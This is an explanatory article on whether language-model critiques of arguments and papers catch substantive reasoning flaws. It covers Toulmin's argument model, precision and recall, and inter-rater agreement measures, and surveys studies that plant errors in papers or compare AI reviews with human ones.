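# Do Language Model Critiques of Arguments Find Real Reasoning Flaws or Only Surface Issues?

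## What counts as a real flaw, and how critiques are scored

People now use language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to criticise essays, draft papers and business plans, and some journals and conferences have begun to run such models alongside their human reviewers. The critiques usually read well, but a page of sensible-looking comments on a bad argument can leave out the flaw that makes it bad. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (Yang, Thelwall and He, 2026) makes this point about scientific reviews, which can be fluent and detailed and still miss the weakness with the largest consequences.

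To test for this, researchers need some idea of what an argument is made of and some way to score a criticism of it. An invented example covers most of the ground. Suppose a city councillor writes:

> The city should open all twelve of its libraries on Sundays. The Northside branch began Sunday opening in March, the month it moved into a new building beside the railway station. Between March and August it lent 20 per cent more books than in the same months the year before. It's a no-brainer. If the other eleven branches follow, lending will rise by a fifth across the city.

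### The parts of the argument

The councillor claims that Sunday opening would raise lending by a fifth across the city, and that the city should therefore do it. The evidence is the Northside figure. The councillor assumes, without writing it down, that Sunday opening caused the rise at Northside and would have the same effect elsewhere.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin published this three-way division in 1958. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains it with Toulmin's own example. Harry was born in Bermuda (the datum, or evidence), so Harry is a British subject (the claim). The step relies on a general rule, the warrant, that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Toulmin added three more parts. A qualifier such as "presumably" marks how strong the step is. Backing is the reason to trust the warrant, here the nationality statutes.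 A rebuttal is a circumstance that would cancel the conclusion, such as Harry's parents being foreigners. The councillor uses no qualifier (lending "will" rise) and offers no backing, and the most likely rebuttal, the new building, is in the second sentence.

Logicians who study everyday reasoning often test an argument for acceptability, relevance and sufficiency, the three criteria listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*. The stated reasons should be true, or at least reasonable to accept, they should bear on the conclusion, and they should give it enough support. Assuming the councillor copied it correctly, the Northside figure is acceptable and relevant, but it doesn't give the conclusion enough support.

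The same tradition handles unstated assumptions with the principle of charity, under which a critic reads the argument in the way that makes it most credible. This often means supplying only the weakest assumption that connects the reasons to the conclusion. A critic who complains that the councillor assumes everyone in the city is free on Sundays breaks this principle, because the argument doesn't need that assumption and refuting it doesn't weaken the argument.

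Toulmin also held that standards of support differ from field to field. A zoologist backs "a whale will be a mammal" with a system of classification, while a lawyer uses statutes to back the rule that someone born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. One before-and-after comparison might satisfy a council committee but not an economist. This is one reason researchers who study critiques of specialist documents recruit specialists to rate the critiques.

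### Four critiques of the same paragraph

Now suppose four readers each send the councillor one comment.

- "'No-brainer' is too casual for a council paper. Try 'the case is strong'."
- "The argument would benefit from more evidence. Consider adding further data and examples."
- "People borrow more in summer anyway, so a rise between March and August may just be the season."
- "Northside moved to a new building by the station in the same month that it started opening on Sundays. The extra loans may come from the move, and the other eleven branches aren't moving."

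A surface critique concerns wording, layout, length or missing detail and doesn't affect the support for the argument. The comment on "no-brainer" is a surface critique because accepting it would leave the case for Sunday opening as weak as before. A substantive critique, if right, weakens the conclusion or the support for it. The comment about the new building is clearly substantive.

The comment about summer would also matter if it were right, because seasonal borrowing would be a serious problem for the councillor's figure. But the councillor compared March to August with the same months a year earlier, which already accounts for the season, so the objection rests on a misreading. Whether a criticism would matter is separate from whether it is true, and a critic can do well on one and fail the other. Researchers call a criticism correct if the problem it names really exists in the document.

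The request for more evidence is harder to classify. It isn't false, since more evidence would help almost any argument, but it is a surface critique because it doesn't identify a specific claim or gap. "You give no evidence that the other eleven branches would respond as Northside did" would count as finding a real flaw, because it identifies an unsupported claim, meaning one for which the document offers no evidence or evidence too weak to support it. There is no sharp boundary between the two versions, and raters will sometimes disagree about comments that fall in between.

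Two more terms complete the set. Significance is how much a correct criticism matters to the document's worth. Evidence, when the word applies to a criticism and not to the document, is whatever the critic offers to show that the criticism holds. The comment about the building comes with a checkable fact from the councillor's own text; "causation is doubtful here" would point at the same broken step with nothing behind it. Yang and colleagues go as far as applying Toulmin's model to critiques themselves, to separate those that a reviewer merely asserts from those that the reviewer argues for. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists rate single criticisms, which they call review items, for correctness, significance and evidence in that order, skipping the later questions once a criticism had failed an earlier one. Applied to the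 four comments, a scheme like theirs might give this:

| Comment | Kind | Correct? | Significant? | Evidence for it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No-brainer" is too casual | Surface | Yes | Marginally | Yes, the quoted phrase |
| More evidence needed | Surface | Trivially | No | Not rated |
| It may be the season | Substantive | No | Not rated | Not rated |
| It may be the new building | Substantive | Yes | Yes | Yes, the move in March |

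A criticism can be about a small detail without being "surface". Yang and colleagues make a different distinction, between criticism of local matters (facts, procedures, reporting) and criticism of a paper's ideas and contribution. The date on which a library moved is a local matter, but it still undoes the councillor's conclusion.

### Precision and recall

Scoring a whole critique takes two numbers. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of the reported flaws that are real.

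If a longer document has five real flaws and a critic makes twenty points, four of which name real flaws, the critic's recall is 80 per cent (4 out of 5) and its precision is 20 per cent (4 out of 20). A second critic that makes only two points, both correct, has 100 per cent precision and 40 per cent recall. Which critic is better depends on the reader. An author with a week left before a deadline may be glad of the long list, but an editor who has to check all twenty points to find the four good ones may prefer the short one. Researchers who want a single number often use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The first critic's F1 is 0.32 and the second's is 0.57.

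A language model can produce twenty points almost as easily as two, so recall alone is very weak evidence of how well it critiques arguments. Comparing two systems also requires knowing how many points each one made and whether the instructions set a limit.

A critic who reports only typing errors can reach 100 per cent precision, so researchers also need significance ratings.

Both numbers also depend on a list of the real flaws, and for most documents no such list exists. If researchers use a list of flaws they already know about, a critic who finds a real flaw outside the list gets no credit for it and may score lower on precision.

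Someone must then decide whether a critic's point matches a flaw on the list. Kim and colleagues split a criticism into its target (the part of the document it concerns), the criticism proper (what is wrong there) and the evidence, and they count two criticisms as similar only if both target and criticism match. In the library example, the comment about summer and the comment about the building both target the 20 per cent rise. A researcher who matched on target alone would credit the summer comment with finding the flaw, even though the critic had misread the paragraph.

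### Writing a critique, judging one, and using one

Finding the problem with the new building is a different ability from recognising, when given both objections, that the one about the building is sound and the one about summer isn't. Rewriting the paragraph to remove the problem is a third ability. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a research survey by Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), treats the three as separate tasks with separate methods and datasets. There are good reasons not to treat a score on one as a score on another.

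A judge doesn't have to come up with the objection, but it can still go wrong for reasons unrelated to the argument. Because experts are slow and expensive, researchers now often use a judge model, a language model that scores critiques instead of writing them. Wu and colleagues list known biases in such models, which can favour an answer for its position in the prompt, its length or its style. A long, technical-sounding version of the summer objection might well score higher than a one-line version of the correct one.

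A revision can fail to improve the document even when the critique is right. The councillor can fix the argument honestly by finding better evidence, such as a branch that began opening on Sundays without moving, or by claiming less. A model without access to the library's records can only weaken the claim, by changing "will rise by a fifth" to "may rise". It can also write a smoother paragraph that makes the gap harder to see, which a reader who scored only the prose would count as an improvement.

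### When raters disagree

Nearly every score described so far rests on people's judgement, so researchers usually have two raters independently judge some of the criticisms and check how closely they agree, which is called inter-rater agreement. The simplest measure is the share of items on which both raters chose the same label, but it overstates how reliable the raters are when one label is much more common than the other. For example, two raters who label nearly everything "correct" will agree on most items even if they haven't read them.

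Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is the standard correction. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement one would expect from two raters who label independently of each other, at their usual rates, then

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two raters go through 100 criticisms and each labels 90 of them correct. By chance, they would both say "correct" 81 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both say "incorrect" 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so the chance agreement, *e*, is 0.82. If they agree on 90 criticisms, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each rater had split the labels evenly, *e* would be 0.50 and the same 90 per cent agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

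The result looks absurd when the labels are more lopsided. In an example from Gwet (2008), *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, two raters agree on 94.4 per cent of 125 cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is slightly below zero. Gwet argues that these measures overestimate chance agreement. Raters can agree by luck only if at least one of them is guessing, and raters who flipped coins would split their labels roughly evenly, so when nearly all the labels are the same there was probably little guessing. Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the kappa formula but replaces *e* with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "correct" labels. When π is 90 per cent, this gives 0.18 instead of 0.82.

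| Labelled "correct" by each rater | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 of 100 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 of 100, with no shared "incorrect" label | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

AC1 is now the usual remedy, and Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest using it in every case. The bottom row of the table, from Vach and Gerke (2023), *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, gives reason for doubt. Each rater rejects ten criticisms, but they never reject the same one. That is the worst agreement possible at those rates, yet AC1 is still 0.76. Vach and Gerke point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), is actually the chance that two independent raters with the same rates *disagree*, so AC1 goes up as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa goes down. They also object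 to describing AC1 values with the verbal scale ("fair", "moderate", "almost perfect") that the statisticians Landis and Koch made for kappa.

This matters for studies of critiques because raters tend to call most criticisms correct. When two scientists rated the same 908 items for Kim and colleagues, they agreed on correctness 85.8 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. The Landis and Koch scale labels that kappa "fair" and that AC1 "almost perfect", but neither label is conclusive. Raters can agree on roughly how many criticisms are wrong and still disagree about which ones, so ratings like these are better evidence of how many criticisms are correct than of whether any single one is. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures together, as Kim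 and colleagues do, and warn against comparing kappa values from different studies.

### What each kind of study can show

Researchers who plant a flaw in a document know at least one flaw a critic should find, so they can measure recall, but only for the kinds they planted. A comparison with human reviews can show what people and models focus on and how much they overlap, but a point that no human raised may still be right. Surveys after real use can show whether authors found the comments helpful, but authors may find comments helpful even when some are wrong. When a question has no agreed answer, researchers can have people rate critiques of a position text, a short argued piece written for the purpose, to learn which objections careful readers find strong.

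## Tests in which researchers plant a flaw and see whether it is found

Most documents come without a list of their real flaws, so researchers who want to measure recall often take a document that seems sound, add a flaw in a known place and give the altered version to the critic. Suppose a more careful councillor had written that lending at Northside rose by 20 per cent and that the new building might explain some of the rise. A researcher could delete the remark about the building and add that Sunday opening caused the increase. The researcher would then check whether the critic reports the unsupported causal claim, already knowing that it is a flaw.

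The researcher can also show the critic the undamaged version. If the critic warns about causation in both versions, it probably does so by habit and not because of the planted flaw.

Detection rates in these tests range from under 3 per cent to over 90 per cent, partly because the models differ. Researchers also choose which flaws to plant, how well to hide them, whether to tell the model to look for errors and how many points it may make, and each choice can change the rate substantially.

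### Breaking the logic of a paper

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) report the most discouraging result in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*. They tested AI reviewers, which are language models or systems built on them that read a document and write a review.

Dycke and Gurevych treat an empirical paper as a chain in which a method produces results, the results lead to conclusions, and the conclusions add up to a finding, which is the paper's contribution. A finding is sound only if its conclusions are sound and together support it, and the same rule applies to each conclusion and its results. A result is sound if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

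Dycke and Gurevych planted flaws only in the later steps, from results to conclusions and from conclusions to finding, because they wanted to test reasoning rather than memory. A reader can check those steps with little more than the paper itself, whereas judging the method takes knowledge of the field.

They took 133 accepted papers from six AI and language-processing conferences held between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then made up to three flawed versions of each paper:

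- To damage a finding, the model turned a correlation into a cause, reversed cause and effect, or dropped a condition that limited the claim.
- To damage a conclusion, it added an outcome that the experiments hadn't produced.
- To damage a result, it weakened or negated the result so that the conclusion no longer followed.

For example, one original paper describes a training method that raised accuracy on a set of maths problems by 5 per cent. The flawed version adds "an even greater improvement of 7%", which none of the paper's experiments produced.

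Even a trivial change to a paper might alter the review, so Dycke and Gurevych also made edits that don't affect whether the argument holds, for comparison. They switched sentences between the active and passive voice, changed American spelling to British, added small language mistakes, or moved tables and captions to the end.

Each AI reviewer reviewed the original papers, along with 391 flawed versions and 540 versions with harmless changes. Dycke and Gurevych measured how much the review of each altered version differed from the review of its original in the number of comments about the research logic, the share of positive statements and the overall score. A reviewer that detects broken logic should comment on the logic more, praise the paper less and give it a lower score. These differences should be larger than those caused by a change of spelling.

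None of the twelve systems showed a statistically significant difference on any of the three measures. To rank the systems anyway, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

*z* = |*L* − *H*| / *s*

for each measure and averaged the three values. *L* is the average change after the logic-breaking edits, *H* is the average change after the harmless edits, and *s* is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. The best system, Reviewer2, which its developers had trained on peer reviews, reached 0.126. GPT-4.1 reached 0.078, which means that broken logic moved its reviews by less than a tenth of the variation that harmless edits caused anyway. An artificial reviewer that always reports the flaw scored 1.702.

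The harmless edits changed the reviews a great deal. Dycke and Gurevych compared the points in the review of an original with those in the review of a harmlessly edited version. On average, the two reviews shared only 27 to 57 per cent of all the points that appeared in either, depending on the system. Two of the systems ran with some randomness, so their reviews would have varied even on identical text, but most ran without it. A review from one of these models is therefore one of many possible selections of comments, and changing a few spellings can be enough to produce a different one.

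### How far that result reaches

A review may mention the planted flaw without changing measurably. Dycke and Gurevych measured properties of whole reviews and deliberately didn't check whether any comment named the flaw, because a good reviewer may have more important things to say about a paper than any one flaw. For example, a model might usually complain about missing error bars but, on the flawed version, complain about the unexplained 7 per cent instead. It would have found the flaw, but the number of comments about logic would be the same, and the tone and score might be too.

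The artificial reviewer partly addresses this worry. Dycke and Gurevych built it by paraphrasing GPT-4o-mini's review of the original paper for each version. For flawed versions, they also added a comment about the flaw and lowered the score. The three measures clearly detected the difference, so they can detect when a reviewer adds a criticism and lowers the score.

The test was easy for this reviewer, though. It only paraphrases, so it keeps 96 per cent of its points after a harmless edit, far more than any real system, and its *z* is high partly because it varies so little.

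Noise alone probably doesn't explain the null result for the real systems, because random changes largely average out over more than 900 edited versions. If the versions were independent, a shift of about a fifth of the usual variation would reach significance more often than not. A real system that reliably added a complaint about the broken logic without dropping another would probably have been detected. Results from the artificial reviewer don't rule out a system that swaps one complaint for another.

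Some of the planted flaws were also slight. In one paper, GPT-4o-mini changed a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807, which a reader could catch only by noticing that it no longer matched another passage. Three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged that 90 per cent of them damaged the paper's soundness, but their chance-corrected agreement on this was only 0.20. They disagreed, for instance, about whether inserting the word "significant" made a claim unsound, so an AI reviewer's failure to flag such an edit may be defensible.

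The results also depend on the models tested. In mid-2025, Dycke and Gurevych tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, two DeepSeek models and Microsoft's small Phi-4, plus three purpose-built review systems that ran on GPT-4o-mini, Phi-4 and the older Llama 2. They also truncated papers that were too long for a model to handle well, so some models may not have received the flawed passage.

Planting more errors does lower the scores a stronger model gives. *PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used models to plant errors throughout whole papers, with an average of more than ten valid errors per paper. GPT-5's mean overall score fell from 7.27 out of 10 for the originals to 6.63 or 6.41, depending on which model had planted the errors. The drop is consistent but small for that many errors, and an author who saw only the 6.41 would have little reason to suspect them.

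So a favourable review from a model of that generation isn't a sign that the reasoning is sound. Dycke and Gurevych's prompts asked for a full conference review on a template, so their study doesn't show whether the same models could have found the flaws if told to look for them.

### Asking for errors instead of a review

In 2023, computer scientists Ryan Liu and Nihar Shah wrote 13 short papers, each with one deliberate error, and produced the first evidence that the wording of the request affects how well models find errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and other models did poorly when asked to review the paper and better when asked specifically for errors. According to Shah's slides in *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 found the error in about half of the papers. The errors it caught included a real fault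 of inference, a false conclusion from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

Xi and colleagues connect this with research on people, whose judgement on each criterion can get worse when they have to assess several at once. A model filling in a review template has to produce a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions and scores as well as check the argument. Another explanation is that a request for errors implies that there are errors, so the model may flag more passages and hit more planted flaws by luck. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the model the same request with the undamaged paper and count the false alarms.

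*FLAWS*, from November 2025, is a much larger test of the direct request. Xi and colleagues started with papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted errors that would matter to each paper, whereas many earlier tests used a fixed list of error types. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list a paper's main claims and then alter the text to introduce a conceptual error that invalidated one of them. After filtering, they had 713 papers with one planted error each. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 118 errors and judged 110 to be valid.

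Five models then read the papers as PDFs, with instructions to return up to ten passages containing errors, the most serious first.

| Model | Error among its top 3 passages | Error among its top 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

These figures are low partly by design. Xi and colleagues removed the errors that looked too easy, then removed each model's planted errors that the same model could also find. At that last step, GPT-5 found just over half of the errors it checked and Gemini just under half. Both models had more help than in the main test, because they could read the source text and knew that a claim had been broken. The 39.1 per cent is therefore GPT-5's success rate on unusually well-hidden errors.

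The scoring was generous in a different way, because a model didn't have to explain what was wrong. It got credit if a passage it flagged overlapped with the erroneous text or if a judge model accepted the match. Even the mistaken summer objection to the library figures would have counted as finding the flaw.

The gap between the two columns shows that GPT-5 ranked the passage fourth or lower in about half of the cases where it found the planted error. An error that invalidates one of a paper's main claims should be near the top of any list of its problems.

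Xi and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 3.7 but replaced it with Sonnet 4.5 because the older model often failed to detect any errors. Sonnet 3.7 came out in early 2025, around the same time as the newest models that Dycke and Gurevych tested. Dycke and Gurevych's null result may therefore be partly due to the models' age, as well as to the request for a review.

### Human reviewers on the same kind of test

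Human reviewers also miss planted errors. The best evidence comes from an experiment that Shah and colleagues ran within the regular review process of a major AI conference sometime between 2022 and 2024. According to the slides in Khuong and colleagues, Shah's team wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a claimed key contribution. All the errors were in the main text. The team collected 79 reviews with the cooperation of the conference's programme chairs.

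Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, reported the outcome from a talk Shah gave at Johns Hopkins University. Fifty-four reviewers made no comment on the part with the error, 19 thought that part was sound, and one questioned it. These counts add up to 74, five short of the total of 79. Makkuni also ties them to the variant with the most obvious error, but 79 is the total for all three variants, so the counts more likely describe the whole experiment. The missing five hardly affect the conclusion, because even if they had all questioned the error, only 6 of 79 reviewers would have done so, or less than 8 per cent.

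Shah also gave the three variants to GPT-4. It found one error every time, found another only sometimes, even when the prompt directed it to the right section, and never found the third.

All three errors were in versions of a single paper, and Shah names generalisability as an important limitation. The comparison was also uneven, because the human reviewers were doing an ordinary review, probably with several other papers to read, while GPT-4 got repeated attempts and, for one error, a hint. Still, the experiment changes how one should read Dycke and Gurevych's result. They didn't test human reviewers, and if Shah's reviewers are typical, broken logic might have had little effect on human reviews too.

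### Results with newer models

Detection rates are higher in the 2026 studies, but each team planted different errors and counted detections differently, so the rates don't show a clear trend.

In January, Tu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 found 51.4 per cent of the errors planted in conference papers when it read each paper in one pass. It averaged 62 per cent when it worked section by section with a shared memory of the whole document. Across the models tested, explicit contradictions and flaws in the logic of a method were easier to find than exaggerated claims, and errors in the abstract were the hardest to find. The difficulty with exaggerated claims is worrying because an author may want a critic to catch them. Such a claim can agree with every number in the paper, so a critic has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support it.

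Nguyen, Hao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics, in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026). The model found 59.8 per cent of the planted errors when a single prompt asked for all the issues in a paper, and 71.6 per cent inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program that has the model read one passage at a time while keeping a running summary of definitions and claims. A comment counted as a hit only if it quoted the altered text and a judge model agreed that the explanation identified the planted error, which is a stricter rule than the one in *FLAWS*.

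The results by error type are evidence against the idea that models notice only small slips. Inside OpenAIReview, GPT-5.5 found 85 per cent of errors in experimental design or analysis, such as reversed causality, and 83 per cent of false claims, but only 47 per cent of small mathematical changes, such as a flipped sign. The paper reports a final rate near 70 per cent for faulty reasoning, such as circular arguments and invalid implications, but is inconsistent about the gain from OpenAIReview. Its main results show a rise from 60 to 70 per cent, while its introduction gives a rise from 36.8 to 68.4 per cent.

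The choice of model mattered more than the program around it. With the same single prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3 per cent of the errors, three cheaper models found about 31 per cent each, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found 14.7 per cent. A free or cheap model's failure to criticise arguments well may therefore not apply to other models.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports an even wider spread of detection rates. GPT-5.5 with a structured prompt found 91.1 per cent of the planted mathematical errors in machine-learning papers and 75.6 per cent in astrophysics papers. Its rate on the astrophysics papers ranged from 18 to 80 per cent, depending on the type of error. Most systems did better the more blatant the errors were. Two open models that their developers had trained on reviews, specifically for reviewing machine-learning papers, found less than 3 per cent of the errors in either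 field.

### How many comments it takes

A model can achieve high recall by making a very long list of comments. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports the length of the list as well as the number of errors found. Litvak planted 100 errors in statistics, measurement, causal inference and generalisation across ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in a first batch, so Litvak made them subtler, often by deleting a key sentence instead of inserting a mistake. The models ran in March and June 2026.

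| System | Planted errors found, out of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per planted error found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | 5.9 |
| Refine.ink (commercial) | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | 4.8 |
| Reviewer3 (commercial) | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

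GPT-5.5 found the most planted errors, but a writer would have had to read about 50 comments to benefit. The comments that didn't identify a planted error aren't necessarily wrong, since the papers already had flaws before Litvak added more. Nobody checked those comments, so the table can't show which system is most precise. Litvak also warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors.

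Using several different models helped more than running one repeatedly. When Litvak ran the same model three times, the extra runs found no more errors, but all the systems together found 93 of the 100. Similarly, Nguyen and colleagues found that six models together caught 83.3 per cent of the errors, while the best single model caught 71.6 per cent. Using more models also adds more mistaken comments, but neither study counted these.

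The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. From one paper, Litvak removed the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of pre-registration (a public plan that researchers file before collecting data). Without these, a reader can't tell whether the authors ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked, a possibility that no system raised. Litvak links this to AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models were poor at identifying deleted text even when they had the original to compare. Seven errors is a small number, and the systems did find other deletions. But missing evidence is a common weakness in arguments, and a critic can't find it by checking the sentences that are there.

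### Planted flaws and real ones

Planted errors may differ from the mistakes people make. In most of these studies a language model wrote the errors, and it may tend to write the kind that language models notice. Tu and colleagues found signs of this. On average, models caught 62 per cent of the errors planted by GPT-5 but only 43 per cent of those planted by Grok 4, and models were often more precise on errors they had planted themselves. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their figures could overstate how well models find the errors that experts care about. Domain experts plant conceptual errors by hand for *SciReview*, a newer benchmark, which avoids this problem but costs much more per error. Researchers have also planted flaws in grant proposals and in papers from the AAAI-26 conference.

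Other researchers have looked for errors that authors made by accident. SPOT (Son and colleagues, 2025) contains 83 papers with 91 errors, drawn from withdrawn papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published research. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) used withdrawn papers and their authors' stated reasons for withdrawing them. Dycke and Gurevych cite SPOT as evidence that AI reviewers can miss obvious errors, and they put GPT-4o-mini's discovery rate in Zhang and Abernethy's study at around 40 per cent.

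That 40 per cent seems to conflict with GPT-4o-mini's failure to react to broken logic. Dycke and Gurevych attribute the difference to the type of error. A model can spot a mistake in a well-known formula by remembering the formula, but memory doesn't help it spot a gap between a paper's results and its conclusion, because that gap is specific to the paper. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different measures. Zhang and Abernethy counted errors found, while Dycke and Gurevych looked for changes in whole reviews.

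A model can score low on a test set of real errors without having read the arguments badly. Xi and colleagues point out that withdrawal notes are often vague about what went wrong, that a withdrawn paper may contain errors besides the stated one, and that commenters on PubPeer sometimes misread the papers they criticise. Some withdrawals also involve matters such as copied figures, which no reader could detect from the paper alone.

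None of this shows how often a model raises a false alarm. Measuring that requires someone to check what it reports. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 mistakes flagged in published AI papers by a checker built on GPT-5 and confirmed 263 of them, a precision of 83.2 per cent. The checker was looking for objective mistakes, which are easier to confirm than weak inferences, so its precision on unsupported conclusions could be quite different. Only some of the mistakes it found could affect how a reader interprets the results.

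## What AI reviews criticise compared with human reviews

A planted flaw tests whether a model can find one particular problem, but not what the model criticises when no flaw has been planted. To study that, researchers collect thousands of reviews and sort the comments by topic, usually without checking whether each comment is right.

### Overlap with human comments

The best-known early comparison is *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2023). It used GPT-4 to comment on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. An automated pipeline then extracted the individual comments from each review and matched those that made the same point.

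On the Nature-family papers, about 31 per cent of GPT-4's comments matched a comment by a given human reviewer. The overlap between two human reviewers was about 29 per cent, after correcting for the number of comments. For ICLR papers, the figures were 39 and 35 per cent.

Comments that fit any paper could also produce this overlap, so Liang and colleagues swapped GPT-4's feedback between papers in the same journal and subject category. The overlap fell from 31 to 0.4 per cent, and from 39 to 4 per cent in the same test on ICLR papers. GPT-4's comments were therefore mostly specific to the paper it was reviewing.

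Overlap with human reviews is still weak evidence that a model finds substantive flaws. Two reviewers who both ask for a symbol to be defined overlap just as much as two who both spot a broken inference. Human reviewers also overlap so little with each other that matching their rate of overlap is a low standard. And a model gets no credit for a real flaw that no human mentioned, which is one reason *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on planted contradictions as well as on their similarity to people.

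Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more likely to make a point if several human reviewers had made it. For papers submitted to Nature-family journals, GPT-4 raised 11 per cent of the comments that only one reviewer made and 32 per cent of those that three or more made. They take this as a sign that GPT-4 identifies the major issues. But the points that several reviewers make may simply be the obvious ones, and GPT-4 still missed about two-thirds of them.

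The topics that GPT-4 and human reviewers raised differed more than the overlap in their comments suggests. In a hand-labelled sample from ICLR, GPT-4 commented on the implications of the research about seven times as often as people did and asked for tests on more datasets twice as often. People were about eleven times as likely to comment on novelty and nearly seven times as likely to ask for an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system to see whether the results get worse.

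The difference in requested experiments matters for finding broken inferences. An ablation tests whether the component the authors credit caused the improvement, which is the same question as whether Sunday opening or the new building raised lending at Northside. Another dataset tests whether the improvement also appears elsewhere. That can be a serious question if the authors claim a general result, but reviewers can easily ask it of almost any paper.

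*Mind the Blind Spots* (Shin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. The models concentrated on technical validity, while human experts spread their comments more evenly over validity, novelty and clarity. All the models gave less attention to lack of novelty as a weakness than the experts did. This may not matter much to someone checking whether an argument holds, because an unoriginal paper can still be correct, but it matters a great deal to an editor deciding whether the paper is worth publishing.

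### What the criticisms are about and how they are argued

In a September 2026 study, Yang and colleagues looked separately at what reviewers criticise and how they argue for it. The study covers 11,560 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 and their 46,748 human reviews, plus one review of each paper written by Gemma3-27B, an open Google model.

ICLR reviewers list weaknesses and questions separately, so Yang and colleagues kept them separate and split each list into individual points. They then used Gemma to label each weakness in two ways.

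The first label separates local criticisms from what Yang and colleagues call high-order ones. High-order criticisms are either conceptual or "metacognitive". Conceptual criticisms concern the reviewed paper's framing, contribution, assumptions or interpretation, and metacognitive ones concern whether its authors recognise the limits and importance of their work.

The second label uses Toulmin's parts of an argument to score how far the reviewer develops the point. A bare assertion scores 1. A point with evidence scores 2, and one that also explains why the evidence shows a weakness scores 3. Backing for that explanation raises the score to 4, and dealing with a counter-argument raises it to 5.

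On average, 45.1 per cent of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified were high-order, compared with 37.9 per cent of Gemma's. Gemma's criticisms scored higher on argument, averaging 1.752 against 1.581 for the human ones, mainly because they more often included an explanation of why something was a weakness. Both averages are below 2, so many criticisms from both sources were assertions without support. The same differences appeared for accepted, rejected and withdrawn papers.

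Gemma made more criticisms of framing and contribution per review than human reviewers did, even though these were a smaller share of its comments. It listed about 13 weaknesses per review, while a human reviewer listed about seven. Multiplying these numbers by the shares gives roughly five high-order criticisms in a Gemma review and three in a human one. However, an author reading a Gemma review had to find them among many more comments about procedure.

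Gemma's questions were more often about why a method worked or how several parts of a study fitted together, while human reviewers' questions more often pointed to a specific revision.

Gemma both wrote the reviews and labelled them, so it might have overrated its own style of reasoning. When people labelled 150 of the weaknesses, their labels matched Gemma's only 65 per cent of the time on whether a point was reasoned (kappa 0.31) and 78 per cent of the time on whether it was high-order (kappa 0.54). Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with Qwen3-32B, a model from a different developer, as the reviewer, the labeller or both. Qwen's labels matched the human ones much more closely (kappa 0.73 on reasoning), and most of the main differences kept the same direction. The direction of these differences is therefore more trustworthy than their exact size. Neither model was among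 the strongest available in 2026.

### What an expert prompt changes

Yang and colleagues tested whether asking Gemma for more substantial criticism would produce it. Using 600 papers, they prompted the model to consider the importance of the research, its theoretical contribution, alternative explanations, and whether the claims, methods and evidence fitted together.

| Average for the 600 papers | Human reviews | Gemma, standard prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
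| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-order weaknesses | 44.6% | 37.7% | 40.6% |
| Argument score (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
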